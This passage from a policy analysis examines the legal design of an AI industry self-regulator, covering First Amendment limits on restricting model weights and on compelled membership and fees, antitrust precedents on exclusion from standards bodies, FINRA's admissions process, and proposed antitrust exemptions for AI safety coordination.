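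No appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Even if they are, the government could still win. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order to take it off a website, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Courts uphold such a rule if it serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing help with biological weapons is clearly important, so a rule limited to models that had failed a published test would have a fair chance of being upheld, unlike a ban on all large open models.

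The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that a film censorship board had to decide quickly and, if it wanted to block a film, go to court and prove its case. An AI agency could adopt similar rules, for instance by letting a developer publish a model unless the agency went to court within 30 days of receiving it.

A foreign lab has no First Amendment rights abroad, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, so a hosting site or its users could challenge an order to remove a Chinese model. Businesses would find it much harder to challenge Thomas's register on these grounds, because a hospital that runs a model to summarise notes is using a tool, and the register would not stop anyone from publishing or reading the weights.

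### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open models unless the models are powerful. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence does not have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it does not need a representative there either. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

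Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if its licence allows only research use, charges for the model or restricts companies with many users. Meta's Llama licences required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so they would not qualify.

A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption completely. Its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, just as it would for a closed model. This is a sensible place to end the exemption, but some of those duties make little sense after publication, because the developer cannot watch for misuse on other people's machines or secure weights it has given away. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model from the market, which would remove the official download but would not remove copies people had already made.

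The systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is also too high to catch many open models automatically. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 took fewer. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which may have used ten times as much computation. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it would need to do so before the developer published the weights, and developers below the threshold do not have to warn it of a release. Requiring 30 days' notice before publishing any model above, say, 10²⁴ operations would give regulators time to test it.

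## Keeping incumbents from using membership to shut out competitors

xAI lost little by staying out of the Frontier Model Forum. If only members of a self-regulator could release frontier models, a startup that the self-regulator turned away would have nothing to sell, and some of the people who turned it away might work for its competitors. American courts have dealt with versions of this problem since the 1940s, mostly under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

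Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning that nobody has to prove harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. A company that proves its case can collect three times its losses.

### Refusing or expelling a competitor

The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared news, and its by-laws barred them from selling it to outsiders. A newspaper could join easily unless it competed with a member that objected. In that case it had to win a vote of the members and pay 10% of everything the AP had collected from competing members in its city since 1900. For a new morning paper in Chicago, that came to more than $400,000. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down these by-laws by five votes to three.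 The Court held that they were illegal even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies. The AP could still set conditions for membership, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned a firm that had not asked to join the exchange. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to exchange members for prices and trades. In 1959 the exchange told its members to cut the lines and refused to tell Silver why. The Supreme Court held that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The Securities Exchange Act required the exchange to police its members, which could justify some restrictions, but at the time the SEC had no power to review a decision like this one. The exchange was therefore liable under antitrust law for cutting Silver off without notice or a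 hearing.

A hearing matters less if the excluded firm can compete without being a member. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), about 100 office-supply shops bought goods through a cooperative, which expelled one of them without a hearing. The shop could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits, about $10,000 in 1978. The Court held unanimously that such an expulsion is not illegal per se unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that firms need to compete. Otherwise, the expelled firm has to prove harm to competition under the rule of reason.

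The Forum today looks more like the stationers' cooperative, since a developer can build and sell a model without it. A private body would be closer to the stock exchange if every cloud company and bank demanded its certificate. Controlling something every developer needs gives a voluntary body a way to bring in holdouts, but it also subjects the body to the strictest antitrust rules when it turns a developer away.

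### Controlling the vote and the board

Incumbents can also admit a competitor and then write a rule against its product. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on a proposal to approve plastic as an alternative to steel for conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel manufacturers had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and paid their fees and travel. Organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct them at the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

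The steel companies had not broken the association's rules. One of them, Allied Tube, argued that it had in effect been lobbying the governments that would adopt the code, and companies may legally lobby together even to hurt a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because private companies with a financial interest had made the decision. A jury had awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million before the damages were tripled.

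An AI body could prevent this kind of recruitment by giving each corporate group one vote, however many engineers it employs. But with only a dozen members, a few large labs could form a majority without recruiting anyone. Independent governors would help, as would requiring staff to publish the technical case for each rule before the vote.

A single insider can do similar damage when a standards body interprets its rules. An executive at a leading maker of boiler controls was also vice-chairman of an engineering society's boiler safety committee. He helped arrange for the society to issue a letter suggesting that a newcomer's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing from the letter. An AI self-regulator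 should therefore have employees with no ties to competing labs make any interpretation that affects a particular model.

The most recent major case involved a state licensing board. North Carolina's dentists elected six of the eight members of the board that regulated them, and those six had to be practising dentists. When non-dentists began whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them to stop. States can usually replace competition with regulation without breaking antitrust law. But in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has this protection only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be active in the market itself, must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review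 their substance, rather than just have the authority to do so.

The ruling would apply directly to an AI self-regulator created by California or New York and controlled by the labs. Congress can make different rules for a federal self-regulator, but the Court's conditions are a good test of whether an agency is really supervising it.

### When federal regulation displaces antitrust law

A self-regulator can hardly do its job if any firm it disciplines can sue it for conspiring with the firm's competitors. Congress can explicitly exempt it from antitrust law, and courts sometimes infer an exemption, called implied immunity, where antitrust law would conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

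In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), investors challenged the fixed commissions that exchange members charged. Price-fixing is normally the clearest antitrust violation, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because Congress had given the SEC power over the commissions and the SEC had actively reviewed them for years. On the same day, in *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), the Court held five to four that restrictions on dealers' trading in mutual-fund shares were also immune from antitrust law, since the SEC had the power to forbid them and had let them stand.

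*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) went further. Sixty investors claimed that ten banks had agreed to make buyers of popular new shares pay extra, for example by buying more shares later at higher prices. The SEC also forbade some of this conduct. The Court nevertheless blocked the antitrust suit, after considering four questions:

- whether the SEC had authority over the conduct;
- whether it used that authority;
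- whether the two sets of laws might produce conflicting requirements;
- whether the conduct was central to the market that securities law regulates.

The Court worried that juries would confuse forbidden agreements with the cooperation that banks need to sell new shares. An AI self-regulator could make the same argument about its members' discussions of when a model is safe to release.

Immunity is riskier for a rejected startup, which may lose the right to sue and have to rely on the supervising agency. If that agency is understaffed or friendly to incumbents, the startup could be worse off than Silver was. Congress can preserve antitrust suits with a savings clause, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Supreme Court later cited that clause as the reason the Act created no implied immunity. For AI, Congress could grant immunity only for rules and decisions that the agency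 had reviewed, and leave private deals among members open to suit.

### How a broker gets into FINRA

The Exchange Act is meant to prevent unfair exclusion before a dispute reaches court. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a securities association must admit almost any registered broker or dealer. It can reject a firm that lacks money, competence or the ability to run its business, or one that has broken the industry's ethical standards and is likely to do so again. It cannot reject a firm based on its volume of business. The association's rules may burden competition only where "necessary or appropriate" to the Act's purposes. If the association plans to reject an applicant, it must give the applicant notice of the specific grounds, a chance to answer them and a written explanation.

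In 1975 Congress created the appeal to the SEC that Silver had lacked. An association must now report each refusal to the SEC, and the applicant can ask for a review. The SEC checks whether the stated grounds are true, whether the refusal followed the association's rules, and whether it placed an unnecessary burden on competition. It can order the association to admit the firm.

A new firm sends FINRA a business plan, financial forecasts and written supervisory procedures, and its managers attend an interview. FINRA judges the application against 14 published standards on matters such as capital, record-keeping and supervisors' experience. It normally has 180 days to decide. If it takes longer, the applicant can ask FINRA's board to order a decision. An applicant can appeal a refusal through the same process used to appeal penalties.

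The official charges are modest. In the 2010s, an application cost between $7,500 and $55,000, depending mainly on the firm's number of brokers. The SEC also requires most firms to hold between $5,000 and $250,000 in capital, and firms that keep customers' money must hold the most. The larger expense is usually the salaries and rent a firm pays while it waits for a decision.

Good rules did not prevent abuse at FINRA's predecessor, NASD. The SEC reported in August 1996 that Nasdaq dealers had too much influence over NASD. NASD ran a system that automatically carried out small orders at the prices dealers quoted. Some day-trading firms used it to profit from dealers who were slow to update their quotes, and the dealers wanted to stop them. The SEC found that NASD had treated such firms unfairly when they applied to join, using criteria that were not in its rules and applying its standards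 inconsistently.

NASD settled with the SEC without admitting the findings. It agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, apply uniform admission standards, and give its professional staff control over regulatory decisions. The Justice Department had separately sued 24 dealers for coordinating their price quotes. By then NASD had operated under SEC supervision for 57 years, so an agency overseeing an AI self-regulator should not assume that applicants' right to appeal will be enough to alert it to unfair admissions decisions. The agency could publish how long each application takes and what conditions are attached, and compare how the self-regulator treats newcomers with how it treats the labs represented on its board.

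### Three legal forms for an AI body

Suppose three large labs lead a safety body that refuses to certify a startup's model, and cloud companies serve only developers the body has certified. The startup's legal position would depend on who created the body.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning **a purely private body**. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on AI self-regulation, calls antitrust "the central limiting doctrine" for private governance. The startup could sue the labs, and probably also the cloud companies if they had agreed to require the certificate. If each cloud company had decided independently to require it, that decision alone would not be an illegal agreement.

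Saying that they had acted for safety would not give the labs much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that the society could not justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. Standards can still pass the rule of reason if they help competition, for instance by giving buyers reliable information. A published test that any developer can take is therefore much safer legally than an agreement not to deal with developers outside the group.

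Support from the White House would not protect the labs either. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the president praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". But in 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of and approved it. A private body can get limited protection under a 2004 law on standards organisations if it follows open and balanced procedures and notifies the antitrust agencies. Courts then judge its standards under the rule of reason, and it owes only actual damages if it loses a case. The law does not extend this protection to the companies that take part.

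Section 708 of the **Defense Production Act** lets the president, or an agency acting for him, sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to deal with a threat to national defence. The government runs the drafting meetings, which are normally open to interested outsiders. The attorney general must consult the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement can then last for up to five years and be renewed. A participant that is sued has a defence for actions it took to carry out the agreement, but it must prove that it followed the rules. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

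The Pentagon has been considering such agreements for its own supply chain. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes a senior official, Michael Cadenazzi, who wanted suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude". The same section could let AI labs share dangerous test results or agree on a delay, but it could not force a lab to sign. It would protect the labs in the startup's case only if the approved agreement covered the refusal. The attorney general should hesitate to approve a certificate that companies must have but their competitors can withhold.

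Congress could create the body by statute, compel membership, require the body to admit the startup if it met published standards, and let the agency overrule a refusal. Decisions that the agency supervised would probably have implied immunity from antitrust law. The startup would gain an appeal but might lose its claim for triple damages, so the appeal would have to be quick enough to save the business.

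| | Private body | Defense Production Act agreement | Statutory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over holdouts | Only through customers or suppliers that demand its certificate | None | Legal compulsion |
| Labs' antitrust exposure | Highest | Low for actions within the approved agreement | Low for decisions the agency supervises |
| Rejected startup's main remedy | A lawsuit after the harm | Complaint to the sponsoring agency, or a lawsuit over actions outside the agreement | Appeal to the agency, then to a court |
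| Likeliest abuse | A boycott described as a safety policy | Rules that suit the companies that wrote them | Slow or biased admissions that the agency fails to notice |

The Cato Institute would divide the statutory body's power among several specialised private evaluators, each answering to an existing agency, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. The government would either make any decision to exclude a lab itself or promptly review the decision before it took effect. Congress would set the deadlines and decide whether a model could be released with interim safeguards during an appeal. Separate evaluators would make it harder for one group of incumbents to block a competitor everywhere. But a general-purpose model might need approval from all of them, so one hostile evaluator could still stop it. It would be simpler to keep one body and take the final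 decision on exclusion away from it.

### What the antitrust agencies said in 2026

The Justice Department and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance (Justice Department, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked for "clear antitrust safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center wanted clearer guidance on topics including standards and safety testing. Their concern about uncertainty is reasonable. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation.

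Antitrust officials have been cautious. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In August FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition among model developers healthy. He was more worried that suppliers of chips, power and construction would squeeze developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His concern is a reason to be careful with access conditions, which would give some of those suppliers a new reason to refuse customers.

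Ferguson became much more critical in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Ferguson as saying that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry". Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

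A private lawsuit soon showed that the legal risk was real. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming paying subscribers. The suit alone does not show that they made such an agreement. Guidance from the Justice Department or FTC would not stop subscribers or competitors from suing, because it describes only what the agencies themselves intend to challenge.

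The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), a bill in Congress, would give companies more protection by exempting two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information or help one another with listed dangers, such as AI that helps build weapons or escapes human control. They could also agree to delay or limit AI development or release if they first told the Justice Department which risk they meant to reduce and how. In court they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Google endorsed the bill in a release from Senator Banks's office (2026). Latta had offered a similar exemption in the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators at one stage secured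 a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

The Senate bill leaves outsiders vulnerable to boycotts. It expressly denies protection for boycotts in the part on sharing information, but not in the part on delays and limits. The second part covers agreements to limit the "use" or "development" of AI, without specifying that the AI must be the companies' own. Several labs and a cloud provider could therefore argue that it lets them refuse computing power to a startup they consider dangerous. The startup might not find out in time to object, because the bill keeps the companies' notice to the Justice Department secret. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that would increase risk overall. Congress could fix this by limiting the exemption to the companies' own models and denying protection for boycotts in both parts.

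Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. They are probably right about shared tests and incident reports. An agreement among the leading labs to hold back their models is much harder to defend without a statute or an approved Defense Production Act agreement.

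### Whether compliance costs favour large labs

Even a fair admissions process can protect incumbents if compliance costs small firms about as much as large ones. Ferguson's complaint about barriers to entry is partly based on this problem, and so is Axios' worry about startups. Thomas, however, considers compliance costs small compared with the cost of training a model.

Nobody knows what an AI self-regulator would cost its members, but a rough figure helps to test both arguments. Suppose compliance takes five engineers at Thomas's estimate of $1 million each, plus $2 million for auditors and fees, for a total of $7 million a year. The five invented developers used earlier to compare coverage thresholds would bear very different burdens:

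| Developer | Share of yearly AI research spending | Share of yearly training spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| Efficient lab | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Rich startup | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| Retailer | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Small lab | 18% | 47% |

Thomas is right about the first three, which have the best current models. Even if compliance cost five times as much, it would take less than 2% of the rich startup's research budget. The same rules could ruin the small lab, so the dispute depends heavily on where the supervising agency sets the coverage threshold. If the scheme covers small labs because their models are dangerous, it can charge fees in proportion to spending and pay for their tests from the general budget.

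Delay could cost a newcomer far more than paperwork. The rich startup spends $2 billion a year on research. If its first release had to wait 180 days, the usual limit for a FINRA application, it would spend nearly $1 billion more before earning anything from the model. The money would not be wasted, because its research would continue, but its investors might not wait. A large lab facing the same delay could keep selling its existing models.

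FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Compulsory regulation may have driven out some small firms, but the financial crisis, falling commissions and a shift towards investment advice, which FINRA does not regulate, also reduced the number. The figures do not show how much of the decline came from compliance costs.

An AI self-regulator should therefore have a much shorter deadline than FINRA, perhaps 30 days for a standard review. If it missed the deadline, the case could go to the supervising agency, which would have another 14 days to approve the release, allow it with safeguards, or ask a court for more time. Approving the model automatically would be dangerous, because the self-regulator might be late precisely when a model had raised difficult questions. If the self-regulator missed its deadlines more often for newcomers than for the labs on its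 board, the agency could take over admissions.

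## Defending compulsory membership against First Amendment claims

Meta might not want to belong to a self-regulator even if it admitted Meta promptly, charged it a fair fee and gave it a vote. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak or support other people's speech. A developer could use it to object to membership itself, if the public might take membership as agreement with what the self-regulator says. It could also object to fees that fund the self-regulator's speech, and to rules that make the developer speak, such as a duty to publish its opinion of its own model's dangers.

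The First Amendment restrains only the government, but that would not protect a private self-regulator's membership rule, because Congress would be requiring developers to join. Morgan (2026) makes a different constitutional claim in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, that a private body like FINRA cannot exercise executive power without properly appointed officers.

### Bar dues, farm advertising and union fees

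Many American states make lawyers join a state bar association and pay its dues. Trayton Lathrop, a Wisconsin lawyer, paid $15 under protest and sued because the bar lobbied the legislature. In *Lathrop v. Donohue* (1961), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against him, but no opinion had a majority. Four justices reasoned that a state may make lawyers share the cost of improving their profession even if the bar also does some legislative work. They treated the case as one about paying dues and did not decide whether the bar could spend Lathrop's money on political causes he opposed.

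In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a bar may spend compulsory dues on activities "germane" to regulating lawyers or improving legal services, but not on unrelated causes. It was clear that dues could fund lawyer discipline but not a campaign for gun control. The Court took this distinction from *Abood*, a 1977 decision on union fees. It did not decide whether a lawyer could refuse to belong to a bar that took up unrelated causes.

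Federal farm programmes raised the question of compulsory payment separately from membership, because growers had to pay for advertising without joining anything. In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), growers of California peaches, plums and nectarines lost by five votes to four because the government already regulated their market in detail and the advertising was part of that regulation. The growers could still run their own advertisements and did not have to endorse a political view. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom company that wanted to advertise its mushrooms as better than other producers' won by six votes to three. It won because the mushroom programme did little except advertise mushrooms in general, so the fee existed to pay for speech.

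Cattle producers lost in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), although their $1-a-head fee also went largely to promotion, including the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Congress had set the basic message and the Department of Agriculture could reject any word of the advertisements, so the Court treated them as government speech. People cannot refuse to fund government speech because they dislike it. The Court left room for a producer to object if the advertisements presented the message as that producer's own.

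An AI self-regulator would resemble the fruit programme if it spent its fees mainly on testing models and enforcing rules, but would look more like the mushroom programme if it mainly published reports about AI risk. This is a reason to be cautious about Thomas's April idea of turning the Frontier Model Forum into the self-regulator. Congress would need to give the Forum real regulatory work before requiring anyone to fund it.

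*Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) put all these fees in more doubt. Mark Janus, who worked for the state of Illinois, had declined to join a union but had to pay it about $45 a month towards the cost of bargaining for him. The Court ruled 5–4 for Janus and overruled *Abood*. Bargaining with a government over pay and pensions affects public budgets, so the Court considered it political speech even when the union did nothing but bargain. Unions had argued that nonmembers would otherwise get the benefits of bargaining without paying, but the Court held that this did not justify the fee.

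The Court did not overrule *Keller*, even though *Keller* relied on *Abood*. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2021), which opposes compulsory bars, argues that the Court made the same mistake in *Lathrop* and *Keller* as in *Abood* by overlooking how political state bars have become.

### How appeals courts have treated bar associations since Janus

In *McDonald v. Longley* (2021), three Texas lawyers challenged their state bar in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court considered itself bound by *Keller* but applied it to membership as well as dues. It held that Texas could not require the lawyers to be members while the bar engaged in activities unrelated to its purpose. A passage quoted in 600 Camp's *First Amendment and Bar Dues* lists three ways to comply: the bar could drop the unrelated activities, the state could regulate lawyers itself and make bar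 membership voluntary, or the state could adopt a hybrid like California's.

Louisiana's bar suspended all its legislative work six days later. Randy Boudreaux, a Louisiana lawyer, kept up his own lawsuit and challenged 17 of the bar's later tweets and emails. In the Fifth Circuit's *Boudreaux v. Louisiana State Bar Association* (2023), he won on several of them, and the court refused to make an exception for trivial violations. The two rulings give a self-regulator some idea of what it could safely say. The AI examples here are rough equivalents:

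| What the bar did | Fifth Circuit's view | A similar act by an AI self-regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbied on the law governing lawyers | Germane | Lobbying on a bill about testing frontier models |
| Ran programmes to diversify the profession | Germane, though controversial | Recruiting model testers from more backgrounds |
| Listed openings for unpaid legal work | Germane | Listing openings for volunteers to look for flaws in models |
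| Praised walnuts and urged lawyers to exercise | Not germane | Giving engineers health advice |
| Promoted holiday charity drives | Not germane | Promoting a charity unrelated to AI |
| Shared an article on young lawyers' student debt | Not germane | Sharing an article on what AI is doing to jobs |

The article on debt was about lawyers, but the court wanted it to be connected with regulating them or improving their work. By that standard, a subject would not be germane to an AI safety body merely because AI developers cared about it.

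The Ninth Circuit's *Crowe v. Oregon State Bar* (2024) takes a narrower view of when membership is a burden. In 2018 the Oregon bar's magazine printed two statements on facing pages inside a single green border. The bar's own statement condemned white nationalism and speech that incites violence, and the other, by seven voluntary lawyers' groups, criticised President Trump by name. Daniel Crowe, a member, objected, and the bar refunded his share of the cost of the issue. The refund settled his claim about payment but left his claim about compulsory membership unresolved.

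On the claim about membership itself, the court asked whether a reasonable observer would take Crowe's membership to mean that he agreed with the statements. Membership of a state bar usually means only that a lawyer has a licence, and the court compared it to other memberships, such as Costco's, that may convey no message. But the court found a violation because the Oregon bar had written as "we" and implied that all its lawyers shared its views. It said that a disclaimer would have prevented the violation, and suggested calling lawyers "licensees", as California does. It expressly disagreed with the Fifth Circuit about a bar's advice on walnuts, reasoning that nobody would think such dietary advice came from the bar's members.

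The Supreme Court declined Crowe's request to resolve the disagreement and reconsider *Keller* on 30 June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Crowe v. State Bar of Oregon*. An AI statute should therefore satisfy the stricter Fifth Circuit rule, especially because xAI's parent, SpaceX, is headquartered in Texas and might try to sue there.

### The claim against FINRA

Alpine Securities, the broker-dealer that FINRA tried to expel, has already made this argument. Its 2022 lawsuit against FINRA included a First Amendment claim, along with several others that Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) lists. Alpine sued in Florida, but a judge there transferred the case to Washington.

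In *Scottsdale Capital Advisors Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2023), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought Alpine's First Amendment claim would probably fail. The government had pointed out that Alpine named no message it wanted to avoid, but Howell relied instead on the strong public interest in holding all brokers to the same standards. She also rejected Alpine's objection to fees, because Alpine complained about FINRA's budget and executive pay without showing that FINRA spent money on anything unrelated to its job.

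Howell's reasoning on membership is incomplete because she did not discuss any alternatives to it. The test she quoted also requires that the government be unable to achieve its aim by means "significantly less restrictive" of the freedom to associate. One possible alternative is direct regulation by the SEC, which Congress had once let brokers choose instead of membership. The government could reply that this proved wasteful, but a court would need to consider how much waste justifies compelling membership.

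The appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine without prior SEC review, but it did not settle the First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 June 2025 (Carlton Fields, *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*). Howell dismissed the whole lawsuit on 23 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026), rejecting the First Amendment claim among others (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). By then FINRA had changed its rules so that the SEC reviews an expedited expulsion before it takes effect. One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal again (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

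FINRA's record in court is encouraging for compulsory membership, but Alpine was a weak challenger. It was fighting expulsion for mistreating customers and had no apparent disagreement with FINRA's public statements.

### The strongest case an AI developer could bring

Suppose Congress makes Meta join a self-regulator whose other members mostly keep their model weights private. The self-regulator publishes a report in which "America's frontier developers" call for limits on open weights, and its staff lobby for a bill to impose them. If Meta sued, its case would have five premises, some much stronger than others.

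Meta would begin by showing that the self-regulator had taken a political position that Meta disagreed with. The government could respond that the self-regulator was only regulating safety. That would be a good answer if Meta objected to a safety test, which governs what a company does, but a lobbying campaign is plainly speech. Meta could easily prove its disagreement because Mark Zuckerberg has publicly argued for open models, whereas Alpine had no comparable evidence.

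Meta would next argue that people would attribute the report to it. This is more plausible for a self-regulator with a dozen members than for a bar with thousands, especially if the report is presented as the view of all members. The government could respond that Zuckerberg's essays have already made Meta's views clear to anyone who follows the subject. A prominent disclaimer would probably defeat Meta's attribution argument in the Ninth Circuit. The Fifth Circuit would not require Meta to prove attribution if the lobbying was outside the self-regulator's purpose.

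However, Meta would struggle to show that it was. If a bar may lobby on the law governing lawyers, a body that regulates frontier models can probably lobby on how developers release them. Under *Keller*, Meta would have a better claim if the self-regulator had campaigned on copyright or taxes, which matter less to Meta than the rules on releasing models.

Meta would then have to argue that *Keller* is wrong. Citing *Janus*, it could say that lobbying on AI policy is political even when it is relevant, just as bargaining over public pay is. Lower courts have to follow *Keller* until the Supreme Court overrules it. Two justices, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, said in 2020 that they were willing to reconsider it, but the Court declined to do so in Crowe's case. The government could also argue that the fees are different. Janus had to pay an organisation to negotiate with the government, while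 most of Meta's fee would pay for enforcing rules. This argument is stronger for fees that fund model testing than for fees that fund lobbying.

Meta's best premise is that Congress does not need to make it join. Electric utilities, for example, must follow NERC's standards but do not have to become members. The government could reply that writing good safety rules takes the developers' expertise and money. That is a reason for Meta to follow the rules and help pay for them, but not a reason to make it a member.

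A court would therefore be unlikely to strike down the whole scheme, but Meta would have a reasonable chance of escaping membership or getting back the money it paid toward lobbying. Exempting Meta could have bigger consequences than the bar cases did. AP reported that the Louisiana order covered only Boudreaux, so the bar went on regulating thousands of other lawyers. An order covering only Meta could free one of the largest AI developers from the rules.

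### Duties to publish and report

A developer could object to a reporting duty even if it didn't have to join a self-regulator. The Supreme Court is fairly tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. In 1985 it let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to add that a losing client might still owe court costs. Its test covers factual and uncontroversial information.

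Requirements that companies express opinions are harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that the reports would force companies to take positions on contested questions. Keeping reports confidential may not make a requirement constitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the same year, the court blocked a duty to assess the harm that online services might do to children, even though companies would have given the assessments only to the state.

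A self-regulator's disclosure rules would be easier to defend if they asked for facts, such as test scores, computation totals and accounts of accidents. A developer could be asked how often its model gave correct instructions for a particular laboratory procedure, but should not have to publish an answer to "Does this model threaten humanity?", which is a matter of opinion. Safety frameworks contain both fact and opinion, because they describe a company's procedures and its view of which risks matter. The rules could specify the risks to test for and let the developer add that it considers some exaggerated.

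### Drafting around the problem

**A statute could bind developers without making them members.** A compulsory register like the electric grid's removes most of the objection to being forced to belong. The statute could call covered companies "registered developers" and forbid the self-regulator from claiming to speak for them. They would still have to follow the rules and pay for enforcement. As at NERC, American developers could decline to join and still vote on standards. Merely renaming members would achieve less if the self-regulator still lobbied with their money.

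Congress could give the self-regulator a narrow purpose, such as testing frontier models for catastrophic risks and enforcing safety rules, and forbid it to campaign for legislation. It should still be able to publish test results and answer questions from Congress. The rule that Louisiana's Supreme Court wrote for its bar after *McDonald* is a useful model. It lets the bar respond to legislators' requests for information, and it requires the board to vote in advance on any position the bar may take and then publish that position to members. Developers that want to lobby together could form a separate association with voluntary dues. California split its bar in much this way in 2018, when a new voluntary association took over advocacy and other activities from the regulator.

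**Compulsory fees should fund only regulation.** The self-regulator should publish a budget detailed enough for developers to see what they are paying for, and offer refunds of fees spent outside the statute's purpose. Louisiana's bar gives lawyers 45 days to object, holds the disputed share of their dues separately, and refunds it or sends the dispute to arbitration within 60 days. If an AI self-regulator with a $50 million budget spent $1 million on unrelated advocacy, a developer that paid $5 million in fees would get back $100,000. But in the Fifth Circuit, a refund does not resolve the First Amendment objection to compulsory membership, so the self-regulator should avoid spending money on unrelated advocacy.

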